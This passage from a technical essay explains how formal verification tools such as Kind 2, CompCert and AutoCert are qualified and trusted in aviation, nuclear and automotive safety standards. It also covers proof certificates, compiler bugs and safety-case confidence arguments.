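2. **Induction step.** Whenever the property holds in k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one.

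With k = 1 this is ordinary induction. With k = 2 the proof for the two-mode controller succeeds:

1. Only roll is active in the first state. Only roll was scheduled, so only roll is active in the second state too.
2. Take any two consecutive states and the state that follows them. On entering the second state, the controller scheduled exactly one mode. In the third state, therefore, exactly one mode is active.

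No step leads to the troublesome state, in which both modes are scheduled, so it can't be the second of two consecutive states. Kind 2 translates each part of this argument into a formula and passes it to an SMT solver, as Dafny and Verus do.

A k-inductive property holds in every reachable state. If it didn't, some run would have a first state where the property fails. By the base case, this state isn't one of the first k, so at least k states come before it, and the property holds in all of them. By the induction step, the property must then hold in this state too, which is a contradiction.

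This is the kind of argument DO-333 calls for. It shows that k-induction is a sound method, regardless of any bugs in Kind 2.

Raising k doesn't always help. An unreachable state may repeat any number of times before it leads to a violation, and then the induction step fails for every k. Kind 2 therefore looks for additional facts, such as "exactly one mode is scheduled" for the two-mode controller. Together with P, this fact is 1-inductive, because if one mode is scheduled now, one mode is active at the next step.

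### Qualifying Kind 2 itself

NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* explains that few formal methods tools had gone through qualification when NASA, encouraged by the FAA, commissioned its study. Rockwell Collins, an aircraft electronics maker, carried out the study between 2014 and 2016 with the University of Iowa, whose researchers develop Kind 2.

Wagner and colleagues describe several obstacles. Most aerospace developers don't know which formal tool suits which problem, and few practising engineers understand what soundness means. Developers of formal tools seldom know the certification process. Cofer, who took part in the study, thought that formal methods researchers also misjudged how much assurance a verification tool needs to be qualified. He wanted to keep the research community's high standards, but thought that requiring them for qualification would discourage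 companies from using the tools.

The case study covered one link in a longer chain:

1. Engineers had drawn the mode logic as a diagram in Simulink Stateflow, a widely used design tool. The diagram served as the low-level requirements.
2. A Rockwell Collins program translated it into Lustre, the language that Kind 2 reads.
3. People translated the high-level requirements from English into Lustre by hand.
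4. Kind 2 checked whether the mode logic met the requirements.

The study covered only step 4. A mistake in step 2 or 3 could lead Kind 2 to prove the wrong statement, and a company that relied on the translator without checking its output would have to qualify the translator too.

Kind 2 could miss an error but not insert one, and the team didn't use its results to drop any other check. Criterion 3 therefore applied, and Kind 2 needed only TQL-5. The team wrote 111 requirements for the tool, which covered:

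- the features of Lustre that the project used
- the rejection of invalid input
- properties that Kind 2 had to classify correctly as true or false

The team then wrote tests for all 111 requirements. Since no one can test every possible Lustre program, they covered a finite part of the language and limited the length of the input. The package applied to one version of Kind 2 with one version of the SMT solver Z3.

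The tests exposed some errors in Kind 2. Under DO-330, a company can still use a tool with known errors if it identifies their effect and the limits they place on the tool's use. Certification experts at Rockwell Collins reviewed the package and judged that it met the requirements. But the qualification was only simulated. In a real project, a company would have to add its own records of configuration management, quality assurance and contact with the regulator, and the regulator would have to accept the result.

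Airbus had already used a similar approach for the A350. *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* (Tinelli, 2015) describes how Alt-Ergo, an SMT solver from French research institutes, was qualified for checking C code for the aircraft. The qualification package had about 600 tests and a 65-page description of the solver's rules, and the developers switched off every feature the package didn't cover. The work took two to three person-months and would have to be repeated for any later version. It also led the developers to review all their code and improve parts of it.

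### Qualifying only the checker

In the team's other case study, Kind 2 was not qualified. It produced a certificate for each result, and the team prepared a qualification package for Check-It, a separate program that checks the certificates. DO-330 allows a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. Cofer points out that a company could likewise get a TQL-5 qualification for a program that verifies generated code, instead of a TQL-1 qualification for the code generator.

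A certificate from Kind 2 starts as a pair (k, φ), where φ is a statement about the system's states. For the two-mode controller, there are two natural choices:

- k = 2 and φ = P
- k = 1 and φ = "exactly one mode is active and exactly one mode is scheduled"

In either case, an SMT solver has to confirm the base case and the induction step for φ, and that φ implies P. Kind 2 first removes facts the proof doesn't need. Mebsout and Tinelli report that it discarded 236 of 243 facts on one problem.

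If the process stopped there, users would still have to trust the solver, CVC4. CVC4 therefore writes out a proof of each answer, and Kind 2 combines these into one long proof for the final checker. The checker only has to follow recorded steps, as an LRAT checker does.

A valid proof could still be about the wrong system if Kind 2 mistranslated the Lustre file into logic. Sundance had a comparable error when it refuted a different query from the one it was given. To guard against mistranslation, the team used a second model checker, JKind, which Rockwell Collins had developed separately and in a different programming language. Both tools translate the same Lustre file. Kind 2 then tries to prove that, given the same inputs, the property is true in one translation exactly when it is true in the other, and writes another certificate for this result.

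The two translations could agree and both be wrong, because the developers of both tools could have misunderstood the same feature of Lustre. Kind 2's predecessor also inspired JKind's design. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume that separate teams make unrelated mistakes. The comparison still catches ordinary mistakes made by only one team, which tests of Kind 2 might miss.

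| | Qualify Kind 2 | Qualify the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements to test | 111 | 82 |
| Estimated effort | Taken as 100% | About 75% |
| Evidence for a particular result | Kind 2 gave correct answers in its tests | The checker accepted a proof of this result |
| Main software to trust | Kind 2 and Z3 | 5,300 lines of C++ and 444 lines of proof rules |
| Translation from Lustre | Kind 2 must get it right | Kind 2 and JKind must not share an error |
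| A new version of Kind 2 | Needs a new qualification | Can use the same checker if the proof format is unchanged |

Tinelli lists nine things that users of an ordinary model checker must trust, and five for one that writes certificates. The shorter list leaves out the model checker's algorithms, its code and its external libraries. In both cases, users still trust the logic, the model of the aircraft software, and the compiler and processor used for the trusted program.

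The saving was about a quarter, less than one might expect from such a reduction in trusted code. Wagner and colleagues also found the certificate approach harder to explain to certification experts, which makes it riskier for a company with a deadline. They expected most avionics developers to qualify the model checker directly, even though certificates give more assurance. Developers have little reason to choose otherwise under the rules, because both packages lead to TQL-5 and the stronger evidence earns no extra credit.

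With a limit of five minutes per tool, Mebsout and Tinelli could produce and check a proof for about 80% of the problems that Kind 2 had solved, or about 60% if the comparison of translations also had to succeed. Engineers would have had to verify the remaining results in some other way. The whole process usually took less than ten times as long as finding the original result.

More seriously, the proofs themselves had gaps. Where CVC4 could not yet justify a step, it used a rule called trust_f, which lets a proof conclude any formula. A checker that allows this rule can accept a false statement even if it works correctly. Mebsout and Tinelli described the rule as temporary.

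### CodeHawk, Java PathFinder and chains of tools

NASA funded a parallel study over the same two years, led by Eric Bush of Kestrel Technology with help from Honeywell and Smart Information Flow Technologies. This team simulated the qualification of two other tools, Java PathFinder and CodeHawk. Java PathFinder is a model checker for Java programs. CodeHawk is a static analyser that uses abstract interpretation to examine a program without running it.

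Abstract interpretation calculates a range that is certain to contain every value a variable can take. If the range for a divisor is 1 to 50, the program can't divide by zero there. If the range is −5 to 50, the result is inconclusive, since the true values may never include 0. The bounds on each neuron in the two-neuron network worked the same way. The soundness argument for such a method has to show that no calculation makes a range too narrow, whereas the argument for k-induction is about runs of a system. DO-333 requires a sound method, so different tools need different arguments to meet it.

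NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a project that first assessed theoretical soundness problems that might affect qualification for three categories of tools. After the two simulated qualifications, the project looked at ways to reduce risk when several formal tools are used in a chain. The Kind 2 study had excluded this problem by ignoring the translation from Stateflow to Lustre. Qualifying each tool separately isn't enough if one tool outputs a Lustre construct and the next interprets it differently.

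### Can tests justify trust in a prover?

Qualifying a tool at TQL-5 consists largely of showing, mostly with tests, that it meets its stated requirements. No finite set of tests proves a tool sound. The standard never states the argument behind TQL-5, but Lawford tried to spell it out. The argument's central claim amounts to "Tool works as specified when used as specified". A company can establish this for Kind 2 by testing 111 requirements, but Kind 2 could still accept a false property that nobody thought to test.

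The history of bugs in SMT solvers supports the objection. The Kind 2 package relied on one such solver, Z3, in which fuzzing later exposed many soundness bugs. Some of these bugs may not have been in the version the package covered, but tests of Kind 2 on ordinary examples would probably have missed those that were.

In *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers*, Ishii, Tomita and colleagues (2026) tested two Simulink model checkers on ten basic types of block, the components from which engineers build a diagram. What a block computes can depend on settings that are easy to miss. For example, multiplying 127 by 2 in 8-bit arithmetic gives −2 with one setting and 127 with another.

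In each test of the first kind, Ishii and colleagues ran a block in Simulink's simulator and recorded the output. The model checker then had to prove that the block gives exactly this output for the same input. The 2020 version of Simulink Design Verifier, which the makers of Simulink supply, passed 94% of these tests, and the 2025 version passed 96%. In tests that compared its answers with those of the other model checker, the two versions passed 80% and 90%, respectively. Some of the failures were timeouts or error messages, which don't threaten soundness, but others were incorrect results.

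The other model checker passed every test only after its developers had used the tests to find and fix many bugs, so systematic testing is evidently a good way to improve a tool. But Ishii and colleagues state that their method can't guarantee agreement with the simulator, because it covers pairs of settings and inputs, not every combination.

Defenders of the rules reply that qualification was never meant to prove soundness. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 Tool Qualification Document* explains that the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage automated tools, which can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. The committee therefore asked for assurance that a tool is at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces. Without Kind 2, engineers might compare two long sets of requirements for the flight guidance system, looking for a combination of buttons that activates two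 modes, and they could easily miss one. If regulators demanded a proof that Kind 2 is sound, many companies would probably go back to checking by hand.

This reply is convincing for Criterion 3, where the tool replaces one check and the company still carries out the others. It is less convincing for Criterion 2 at Level C, where the company may drop other checks because of the tool's result, but TQL-5 still sets no requirements for how the developers built the tool. The comparison with manual work is also incomplete, because a bug in a popular model checker can affect every project that triggers it, while an error missed by a reviewer affects only one.

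### Rules and practice in 2025 and 2026

The rules have hardly changed since the NASA studies. In 2026 the FAA (in *AC 20-115D*) and EASA (in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*) still recognised the 2011 editions of DO-178C, DO-330 and DO-333. In 2015 Cofer wondered whether DO-330 could be revised so that the evidence it requires more closely matches what makes a formal tool trustworthy, but neither agency's guidance lists such a revision. The FAA doesn't require companies to use these documents, but a company that uses them must follow them in all applicable respects. Companies with established processes under the older DO-178B, including its rules for tools, may keep using them for new software under certain conditions.

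Companies also use formal tools for tasks that require less trust. *Software is infrastructure* describes how Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, used SMT-based model checkers to generate tests and automate reviews for systems such as crew alerts and flight controls. Some of these systems need thousands of tests, and the tools can save hundreds of person-days. The test generator doesn't need to be qualified if engineers review the tests it produces.

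Frequent updates remain a problem. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a research tool that verifies programs in C and other languages, calls qualification under DO-330 the most significant obstacle to using the tool for certification. The tool's developers add features quickly, and each release that changes what it can do may need a new qualification. A company can avoid this by staying with an old version, but then it keeps the bugs that later versions fix.

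Certificates were meant to solve this problem, since a qualified checker can stay the same while the model checker improves. Kind 2 still produces them, now with cvc5 instead of CVC4, but the gaps that were supposed to be temporary remain. Kind 2's current documentation, *Proof Certificates*, states that by default the proofs contain steps that the checker accepts on trust. An option makes these gaps smaller, though probably more numerous. It is off by default because it also makes the proofs orders of magnitude larger and slower to check.

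## CompCert: a compiler with a correctness proof, tested and qualified

Kind 2 checks a model of the software and Verus checks its source code, but the processor runs machine instructions that a compiler produces from that code. Most compilers also optimise the program, rewriting it to make it faster. If the compiler makes a mistake, called a miscompilation, the machine code can violate a property proved about the source.

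*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a bug in a version of the GCC compiler that came with the Ubuntu operating system. A short function tested whether 1 is greater than 255, and the compiled code returned true at every optimisation setting. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* explains that aviation rules take the risk of such bugs into account, so a company can use an analysis of source code as evidence about the machine code only if the company shows that compilation preserves the property analysed.

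CompCert is a compiler for most of the programming language C, and it comes with a machine-checked proof that it doesn't miscompile. Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote the proof and most of the compiler in Rocq. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) report in *CompCert* that the proof took six person-years and about 100,000 lines. They include developers of CompCert, staff of AbsInt, which sells it, and engineers at MTU, an engine maker that uses it, so they are not neutral.

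### The theorem

The theorem compares what two programs do, as seen from outside. A behaviour consists of a program's inputs and outputs, in order, and whether it stops, crashes or runs forever. Let S be the source program and C the compiled one. If CompCert produces C without reporting an error, then every behaviour of C meets one of two conditions:

- S allows the same behaviour.
- S allows a behaviour that reaches an undefined operation, and C does the same as S up to that point.

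The definition of C leaves some operations undefined, such as division by zero, and a compiler may then do anything. Suppose a program writes to position 2 of an array that has only positions 0 and 1. The compiled program may overwrite unused memory and finish normally, or it may overwrite the address it needs to return to and jump somewhere unpredictable. CompCert may also delete the write if nothing reads the array.

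If S has no undefined behaviour, only the first condition remains:

Behaviours(C) ⊆ Behaviours(S)

The two sets need not be equal. For example, when an expression calls two functions, C often allows the calls to run in either order, and the compiler picks one.

A property that holds for every behaviour of S therefore holds for every behaviour of C. For the traffic light, this means the compiler can't swap two instructions so that one light turns green before the other turns red. This guarantee requires the programmer to mark the memory locations that control the lamps as "volatile", because otherwise CompCert doesn't count writing to them as output. The theorem doesn't cover how long the compiled program takes or how much memory it needs.

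### Twenty passes and one proof

CompCert translates a program in 20 passes, through 11 intermediate languages. Each language has a formal definition of what its programs do, so the developers could prove each pass of the main translation correct separately. Take a pass that replaces x = 2 + 3 with x = 5. The proof imagines the old and new programs running side by side and defines when their states match. Here they match if both programs are at corresponding points and every variable has the same value. The rest resembles the invariant proof for the traffic light:

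1. The two programs start in matching states.
2. Whenever one program takes a step, the other can take corresponding steps that produce the same output and lead to matching states again.
3. By induction, the programs produce the same output throughout.

Other passes need a more complicated definition of matching. For example, after the pass that assigns variables to the processor's registers, the value of x must equal the contents of whichever register or memory location now holds x. Since each pass preserves behaviour, the whole sequence does too.

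The code that chooses the registers is written in OCaml and has no correctness proof. CompCert checks its output before using it, much as a verified checker checks the output of a SAT solver.

### Six years of computing time

Yang and colleagues tested whether such a proof makes a practical difference. Their tool Csmith generates random C programs, each of which prints a single number that depends on the final values of its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers printed. If one compiler's number differed from the others, that compiler was probably wrong.

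The hard part was generating programs with only one correct result. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of choice left to the compiler, any of which could make a program give different results under two correct compilers. Csmith avoids them by analysing each program as it generates it and by adding run-time checks.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently miscompiled another. Most of the reports concerned GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source compilers:

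| Part of the compiler | GCC | LLVM | CompCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end, which reads the source code | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Middle end, which does most of the optimising | 49 | 75 | 0 |
| Back end, which produces processor instructions | 17 | 74 | 2 |
| Not classified | 13 | 43 | A handful of crashes |

All six front-end bugs in CompCert were in code that the proof didn't cover. One affected the expression −1 <= (1 && x). The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but the code CompCert generated evaluated it as false. Leroy then extended the proof to cover the type conversions behind such errors. The two back-end bugs occurred because CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor didn't limit the size of a number that has to fit into 16 bits. The assembler, which turns CompCert's text output into machine code, rejected the oversized numbers.

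Yang and colleagues then spent about six years of processor time testing the version of CompCert under development in early 2011 and found no miscompilation. They found miscompilations in every other compiler they tested.

### What the experiment says about proof

The proof is a more plausible explanation for CompCert's lower bug count than its simplicity, although CompCert does optimise less than GCC. In the same study, GCC and LLVM had 23 bugs between them that appeared even with optimisation switched off, and TCC, a very simple compiler that hardly optimises at all, was much buggier than either. CompCert also had no bugs in the middle end, where GCC had most of its own.

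The experiment is weaker evidence about parts of C that Csmith didn't generate at the time, including floating-point numbers, recursion and dynamic memory allocation. It also tested only one verified compiler, whose developers were exceptionally skilled. Six of CompCert's bugs produced wrong code without a warning, so users could not assume that "verified" covered the entire compiler.

High test coverage is poor evidence that a compiler is correct. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 random programs to GCC's own test suite, the share of GCC's code that the tests ran rose by less than half a percentage point. The existing tests had already run nearly all of the same lines without exposing the bugs that random testing found.

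Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result. They suggest that this is because compilers differ greatly in how they represent a program internally, which is where most of the bugs occur. Comparing independent tools may thus work better for compilers than it did for the students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, which failed together despite being written separately.

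### Bugs outside the proof

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) goes through everything a CompCert user has to trust and collects the known bugs in each part.

| Trusted part | A real bug |
|---|---|
| Rocq's proof checker | Types with more than 255 constructors once allowed a proof of False, with no known effect on CompCert |
| The tool that turns Rocq code into OCaml, and OCaml itself | None known to cause a miscompilation |
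| Axioms, including those that link the proof to unproved OCaml code | None found |
| The formal definition of C and the unproved part of the front end | CompCert gave an array 3 bytes instead of 4 because it confused two variables with the same name |
| Code that expands "pseudo-instructions" into real ones | Copying a block of memory could go wrong on four types of processor, with no error message |
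| Code that prints the instructions as text | Some multiply-and-add instructions had their inputs in the wrong order |
| The formal description of the processor | It omitted some registers that a pseudo-instruction overwrites |
| The assembler and linker | Outside the proof, with no bug reported |
| Links to code from other compilers, and the runtime library | CompCert assumes that requests for memory never fail, though no known optimisation relies on this |

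None of the bugs was in a part the proof covers. Most were in the last stage, where unproved code expands and prints instructions. Monniaux and Boulmé attribute the bugs to ordinary causes, such as too few tests and tedious code with many cases. They point out that researchers have put much of their effort into removing axioms and verifying the translation to OCaml, where nobody had found a bug that affected CompCert. They would rather see CompCert's description of each processor tested against the real one.

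Some of CompCert's pseudo-instructions overwrote the register that holds a function's return address, but the formal description didn't mention this. The omission did no harm at the time because CompCert never kept anything important in that register. But a common optimisation leaves the return address there throughout any function that calls no other function. If a developer had added it, its proof would still have gone through, even though the compiled functions could have returned to the wrong place.

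A similar concern kept the seL4 project from relying on CompCert. Gernot Heiser, who led the design of seL4, argued that CompCert's definition of C might differ from the one in seL4's Isabelle proofs. The two proofs could then both be correct without together proving anything about the machine code. Heiser preferred to compile with GCC and verify the result, as the seL4 developers do on some processors.

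*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes later work on memory copying. Framatome, which builds protection systems for nuclear reactors, uses CompCert to compile programs that copy many small blocks of data. CompCert generated slow code for these copies, but changing its unproved memory-copy code to fix this would have been risky. Berard and Kreckel therefore added a proved pass to a research version of CompCert. It merges neighbouring copies and splits the result into pieces that correspond directly to processor instructions, so only a simple translation of each piece remains unproved. The functions that route input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average, and 1.9 times as fast once Framatome's own code generator put the signals in a better order. The change had not yet reached Framatome's product.

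### Emergency generators for nuclear plants

MTU makes diesel engines that drive emergency generators in nuclear power plants. If the grid fails, these generators power the systems that control and cool the reactor. A digital control unit keeps each engine at the required speed, or at a standstill. The unit's software must meet IEC 60880, the international standard for software that performs the most important safety functions in a nuclear plant.

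MTU had used a conventional compiler, with optimisation switched off to reduce the risk of errors. New compiler bugs were still found occasionally, and engineers had to assess each one and sometimes change their code to avoid it. Once the supplier stopped supporting that version, MTU would have had to pay for continued bug checks or qualify a newer version.

In 2017 MTU qualified CompCert instead, according to AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation*. MTU's policy for any critical tool requires evidence of a structured development process, good experience in use, and validation. Kästner and colleagues describe how the evidence for CompCert was divided up:

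| Step | Tool | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the source files | GCC | A test suite for the few features that MTU's coding rules allow |
| Excluding undefined behaviour | Astrée, a static analyser | A sound analysis of the source code |
| Compiling to assembly | CompCert | The proof, plus a public test suite for the unproved parts |
| Assembling and linking | GCC | A comparison of the finished program with CompCert's internal version |

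A program called Valex makes the comparison in the last row. It converts the machine code back into instructions and checks that every compiled function is present and matches, and that variables have the right sizes and starting values. Like a solver's certificate, this check gives evidence about one output. The check should also reveal an instruction that CompCert printed wrongly, because Valex doesn't use the printed text. MTU had to qualify Valex and Astrée as well. It also tested the complete control software in a simulator before trying it on an engine.

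The proof was not enough by itself because the theorem doesn't cover all of the front end, stops before the assembler, and allows the compiled program to do anything if the source code has undefined behaviour. MTU's other evidence fills these gaps. Berard and Kreckel describe a broader consensus that a company using tools for nuclear software should show that each tool preserves the meaning of its input, as a compiler proof does, and should also check the output by different methods.

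Besides giving MTU confidence in the compiler, the proof allowed the company to switch on optimisation, which reduced the longest possible response time by about 28% and the memory needed for the program's stack by about 40%. MTU had run the old compiler without optimisation, so CompCert isn't necessarily better at optimising.

Framatome combines proof and checking differently. Its engineers draw diagrams in which blocks such as adders and multipliers pass signals to one another, and a program turns each diagram into C. A second program, which shares no code with the first, then compares the C with the diagram. It checks that both have the same blocks and connections, and that each block runs only after the blocks that supply its inputs. Two unconnected blocks may run in either order. CompCert compiles the code only if this check succeeds.

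Berard and Kreckel don't expect any of this to replace tests of the complete system. They see the main benefit for the model checking and simulation that engineers usually do on the diagrams, because those results apply to the reactor's software only if every translation step is correct.

### How other industries classify tools

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, which bases the treatment of a tool on two questions. The first is tool impact: a tool is TI1 if there is an argument that it can neither introduce an error nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. The second is error detection, which Siemens summarises as high (TD1), medium (TD2) or lower (TD3) confidence that somebody or something will prevent or catch the tool's errors. Together they give a tool confidence level:

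- TI1, or TI2 with TD1, gives TCL1, and the tool needs no qualification.
- TI2 with TD2 gives TCL2.
- TI2 with TD3 gives TCL3, where the risk of an undetected error is highest.

Arm says in its guidance, which uses the 2018 edition, that a compiler and its associated tools would generally be TCL3. The misprinted instructions and faulty memory copies are good reasons not to claim TI1 on the basis of CompCert's theorem. A company could more plausibly accept TI2, present the proof as evidence for qualification, and use Valex and tests of the compiled program to argue for better error detection.

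IEC 61508, a general standard on which several industries base their own, looks at what the tool produces. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, gives the three classes with examples:

- **T1** tools produce nothing that can end up in the executable program, such as a text editor.
- **T2** tools help to test or verify the program, so they can miss an error but not create one. A static analyser is an example.
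- **T3** tools produce output that contributes to the program, directly or indirectly. An optimising compiler is an example.

CompCert is therefore T3, even with its proof. A company needs evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification, and few compilers have evidence as strong as CompCert's theorem. In practice, much weaker evidence can be enough. In a sample form that EL-Sayed shows for a product at the second of the standard's four safety levels, the evidence for the compiler is its good reputation in the industry and the developers' successful use of it on many projects. Yang and colleagues found miscompilations in several compilers that engineers routinely use for safety-critical systems, so a good reputation is weak evidence.

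A proof assistant that checks a proof about the software would be T2, because it could accept a false proof but couldn't alter the program. Under ISO 26262 it would be TI2, and its confidence level would depend on what other checks the company runs. If an independent checker examines every proof and the company still runs its usual tests, it has a good argument for TD1 and so for TCL1. If the proof replaces the tests and nobody rechecks it, the proof assistant could be TCL3. A proof assistant can also generate code, as Rocq does for most of CompCert, and it becomes a T3 tool if a company puts the generated code into its product.

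| | Compiler such as CompCert | Proof assistant that only checks proofs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | TI2, usually TCL3 | TI2, from TCL1 to TCL3 depending on other checks |
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | T3 | T2 |

EL-Sayed criticises the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 for not requiring an analysis of the risks from tool errors and for not varying its requirements for T2 and T3 tools by safety level. The draft third edition, as EL-Sayed described it in 2024, would do both. At the highest safety level, a tool that generates code would need the strictest of four grades of evidence if nothing catches its errors, but only the least strict if users detect them directly in its input or output. Companies that run checks like the one Valex performs would therefore need less strict evidence for the tool.

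The draft isn't in force yet, so the 2010 edition still applies. IEC (2026) lists the draft as in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC 60880 is also due for replacement. A new joint edition with the engineering association IEEE reached its final draft in 2026, but in September IEC (2006) was still on sale as the current standard.

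## An unmanned aircraft: keeping the tool argument apart from the safety case

A proof about an autopilot does not by itself show that the aircraft is safe. Someone also has to explain which danger the proof addresses, what else could go wrong and why the tool's answer is trustworthy. In many industries, companies do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

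DO-178C doesn't explain why meeting its objectives is enough. As Rushby writes in *Formalism in Safety Cases* (2010), the people who write such standards presumably discuss the reasons but don't record them. A company that presents a safety case, by contrast, has to write the reasons down for a particular system.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The security company NCC Group (2024) defines a claim as an assertion that somebody wants others to accept. Evidence is the basis for accepting the claim, an argument links the two, and a defeater is a reason for doubt.

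For the traffic light, the top claim might be that the junction is acceptably safe for ordinary traffic. The authors could support it by showing that each hazard is under control:

- **Both lights turn green at once.** The evidence is the proof of Safe(P).
- **A late car is still crossing when the other road gets its green.** The evidence is a study of crossing times and a delay that the town added.
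- **Both lights go dark.** The evidence is a test of the backup battery.

The proof supports only one of these. The final step, from three controlled hazards to a safe junction, also depends on the list of hazards being complete, which no proof about the controller can establish.

A real safety case can run to thousands of pages. Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, cites a study in which William Greenwell and colleagues found logical fallacies in all three industrial cases they examined. Two reviewers read each case and found considerably different flaws. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, describes other weaknesses in current practice, where authors look for confirmation that the system is safe, write the case after the fact or treat it as paperwork.

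### The Swift's ailerons

Denney and Pai, in *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, show how a formal proof can fit into the safety case for the Swift, an unmanned aircraft. A safety analysis had led to the requirement that, during descent, the autopilot correctly compute the control value for the ailerons, the hinged wing surfaces that make an aircraft roll.

Denney and Pai used AutoCert, a tool that analyses source code, to verify this:

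1. An engineer translates the requirement into a formula in AutoCert's input language.
2. AutoCert infers facts that hold at particular places in the code. From these it generates verification conditions, which are formulas that together guarantee the requirement.
3. Automatic theorem provers try to prove each condition.
4. Where AutoCert can neither break a requirement down further nor generate a condition, a person has to inspect the code.

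Suppose one line of code subtracts the actual roll angle from the wanted one, and the next multiplies the difference by a constant k. The requirement is that the result equals k × (wanted − actual). AutoCert could split this requirement into one statement about each line and generate a condition for each statement.

Most safety cases would cite only the tool's final result, which would give a reviewer little basis for judging whether the result is trustworthy and whether it supports the claim above it. Denney and Pai's program AdvoCATE therefore converts AutoCert's output into an evidence argument, a tree of smaller claims that ends in references to individual proofs, and attaches this tree below the aileron claim. A reviewer can then trace the requirement down to the lines of code and the proofs that support it. Denney and Pai (2022) report in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*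 that they and their colleagues have used AdvoCATE in real projects with unmanned aircraft.

The evidence argument contains claims about the aircraft's software, but the proof also depends on claims about the tool:

| Claim | Subject | In the evidence argument? |
|---|---|---|
| The autopilot computes the aileron value correctly during descent | Aircraft | Yes |
| A certain formula holds at a certain place in the code | Aircraft | Yes |
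| Each verification condition has a proof | Aircraft | Yes |
| AutoCert's conditions are enough to guarantee the formula | Tool | No |
| The theorem provers accept only valid proofs | Tool | No |

Denney and Pai leave the argument about the tool to future work. Basir, Denney and Fischer had earlier wanted to combine the safety case for a program with a complementary one for the logic and the certification system behind it. Graydon observes in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that by 2012 the scope had shrunk to proofs that code meets a formal specification.

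### Hazards in one argument, doubts in another

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposes dividing the safety case into two linked arguments. The safety argument covers only hazards and how the system controls them, so every claim in it must be about the system or its parts. Claims about tools go in a separate confidence argument, which gives the reasons for believing the safety argument.

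A safety argument asserts more than its explicit claims. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three kinds of assertion, and each needs its own justification:

- **Inference:** the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one.
- **Context:** a document that the argument relies on, such as the list of hazards, is the right one and is accurate.
- **Evidence:** a test report or proof supports the claim it stands under.

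An "assurance claim point" marks each such link and points the reader to the matching part of the confidence argument. For a piece of evidence, that part has two halves, one on whether the evidence is trustworthy and one on whether it is appropriate for the claim. These correspond to the two questions that Denney and Pai raise about AutoCert's output.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary insulin pump. The safety argument covers hazards such as low blood sugar, electric shock and infection, and it relies on a document describing the pump's design. The word processor used to write that document might have corrupted it. This doubt is about the document rather than a hazard of the pump, so it belongs in the confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues can accept the doubt because nobody has reported such a fault in the word processor, and tests of the pump would reveal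 any difference from the document.

These two reasons follow a general pattern. For each remaining doubt, the people making the case have to show either that contrary evidence is unlikely to exist or that the rest of the case hardly depends on the point in doubt. If they can show neither, they can gather more evidence, add another line of argument, restrict how people use the system or change its design. They can't remove every doubt, so Hawkins and colleagues want the effort to match the risk.

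### A confidence argument for the aileron proof

Applied to the Swift, the method would put an assurance claim point between the aileron claim and AutoCert's proof. Denney and Pai did not write the confidence argument for this point, but it could have four branches:

| Branch | Claim | Possible support | A doubt that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalism | The rules and axioms yield only true statements about the code | A published soundness argument, and tests of the axioms against an executable model | The axioms describe real numbers, but the autopilot rounds |
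| Tool | AutoCert generates every condition it should, and the provers accept only valid proofs | A record of past defects, tests, and an independent checker for the proofs | Nothing independent checks how AutoCert generates the conditions |
| Specification | The formula expresses what the aircraft needs | Review by control engineers, and simulated descents | The formula has the wrong sign, so the aircraft would roll the wrong way |
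| Tool use | Engineers ran AutoCert correctly on the code that will fly | Records of versions, settings and manual inspections | Someone changed the code after the proof |

The formalism and tool branches concern whether the proof is trustworthy, and the other two concern whether it is appropriate. Different people have to judge these two questions, because a logician can assess the formalism without knowing anything about aircraft, but only someone who knows the Swift's controls would notice a wrong sign.

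To address the doubt that a prover accepted an invalid proof, the team could run a different prover on the same conditions and, if it succeeds, argue that the first prover is unlikely to have been wrong. The team could also point to simulated flights, which would probably expose a badly wrong aileron value. Rounding needs a different answer, such as calculating the largest possible error and claiming that the aircraft tolerates it. The claim about tolerance concerns the aircraft, so it belongs in the safety argument.

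### Arguments that other projects can reuse

Safety engineers at the University of York later turned this kind of separation into templates for formal verification. *Developing Assurance Cases for D-MILS Systems*, by Hawkins, Kelly and Habli, describes templates that a program can largely fill in from models of the system. D-MILS was a European project on high-assurance systems spread over several computers.

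According to D-MILS's *D4.3 Integration of formal evidence and expression in MILS assurance case* (2015), the main argument has to establish that:

- the formal properties capture the informal ones
- the model satisfies the formal properties
- the implementation follows the model
- the platform and the environment behave as the proof assumes

A separate module covers whether the verification process is trustworthy. It has distinct claims for the technique, the tool, its users, and its input and output files. These claims are similar to the four branches for the aileron proof.

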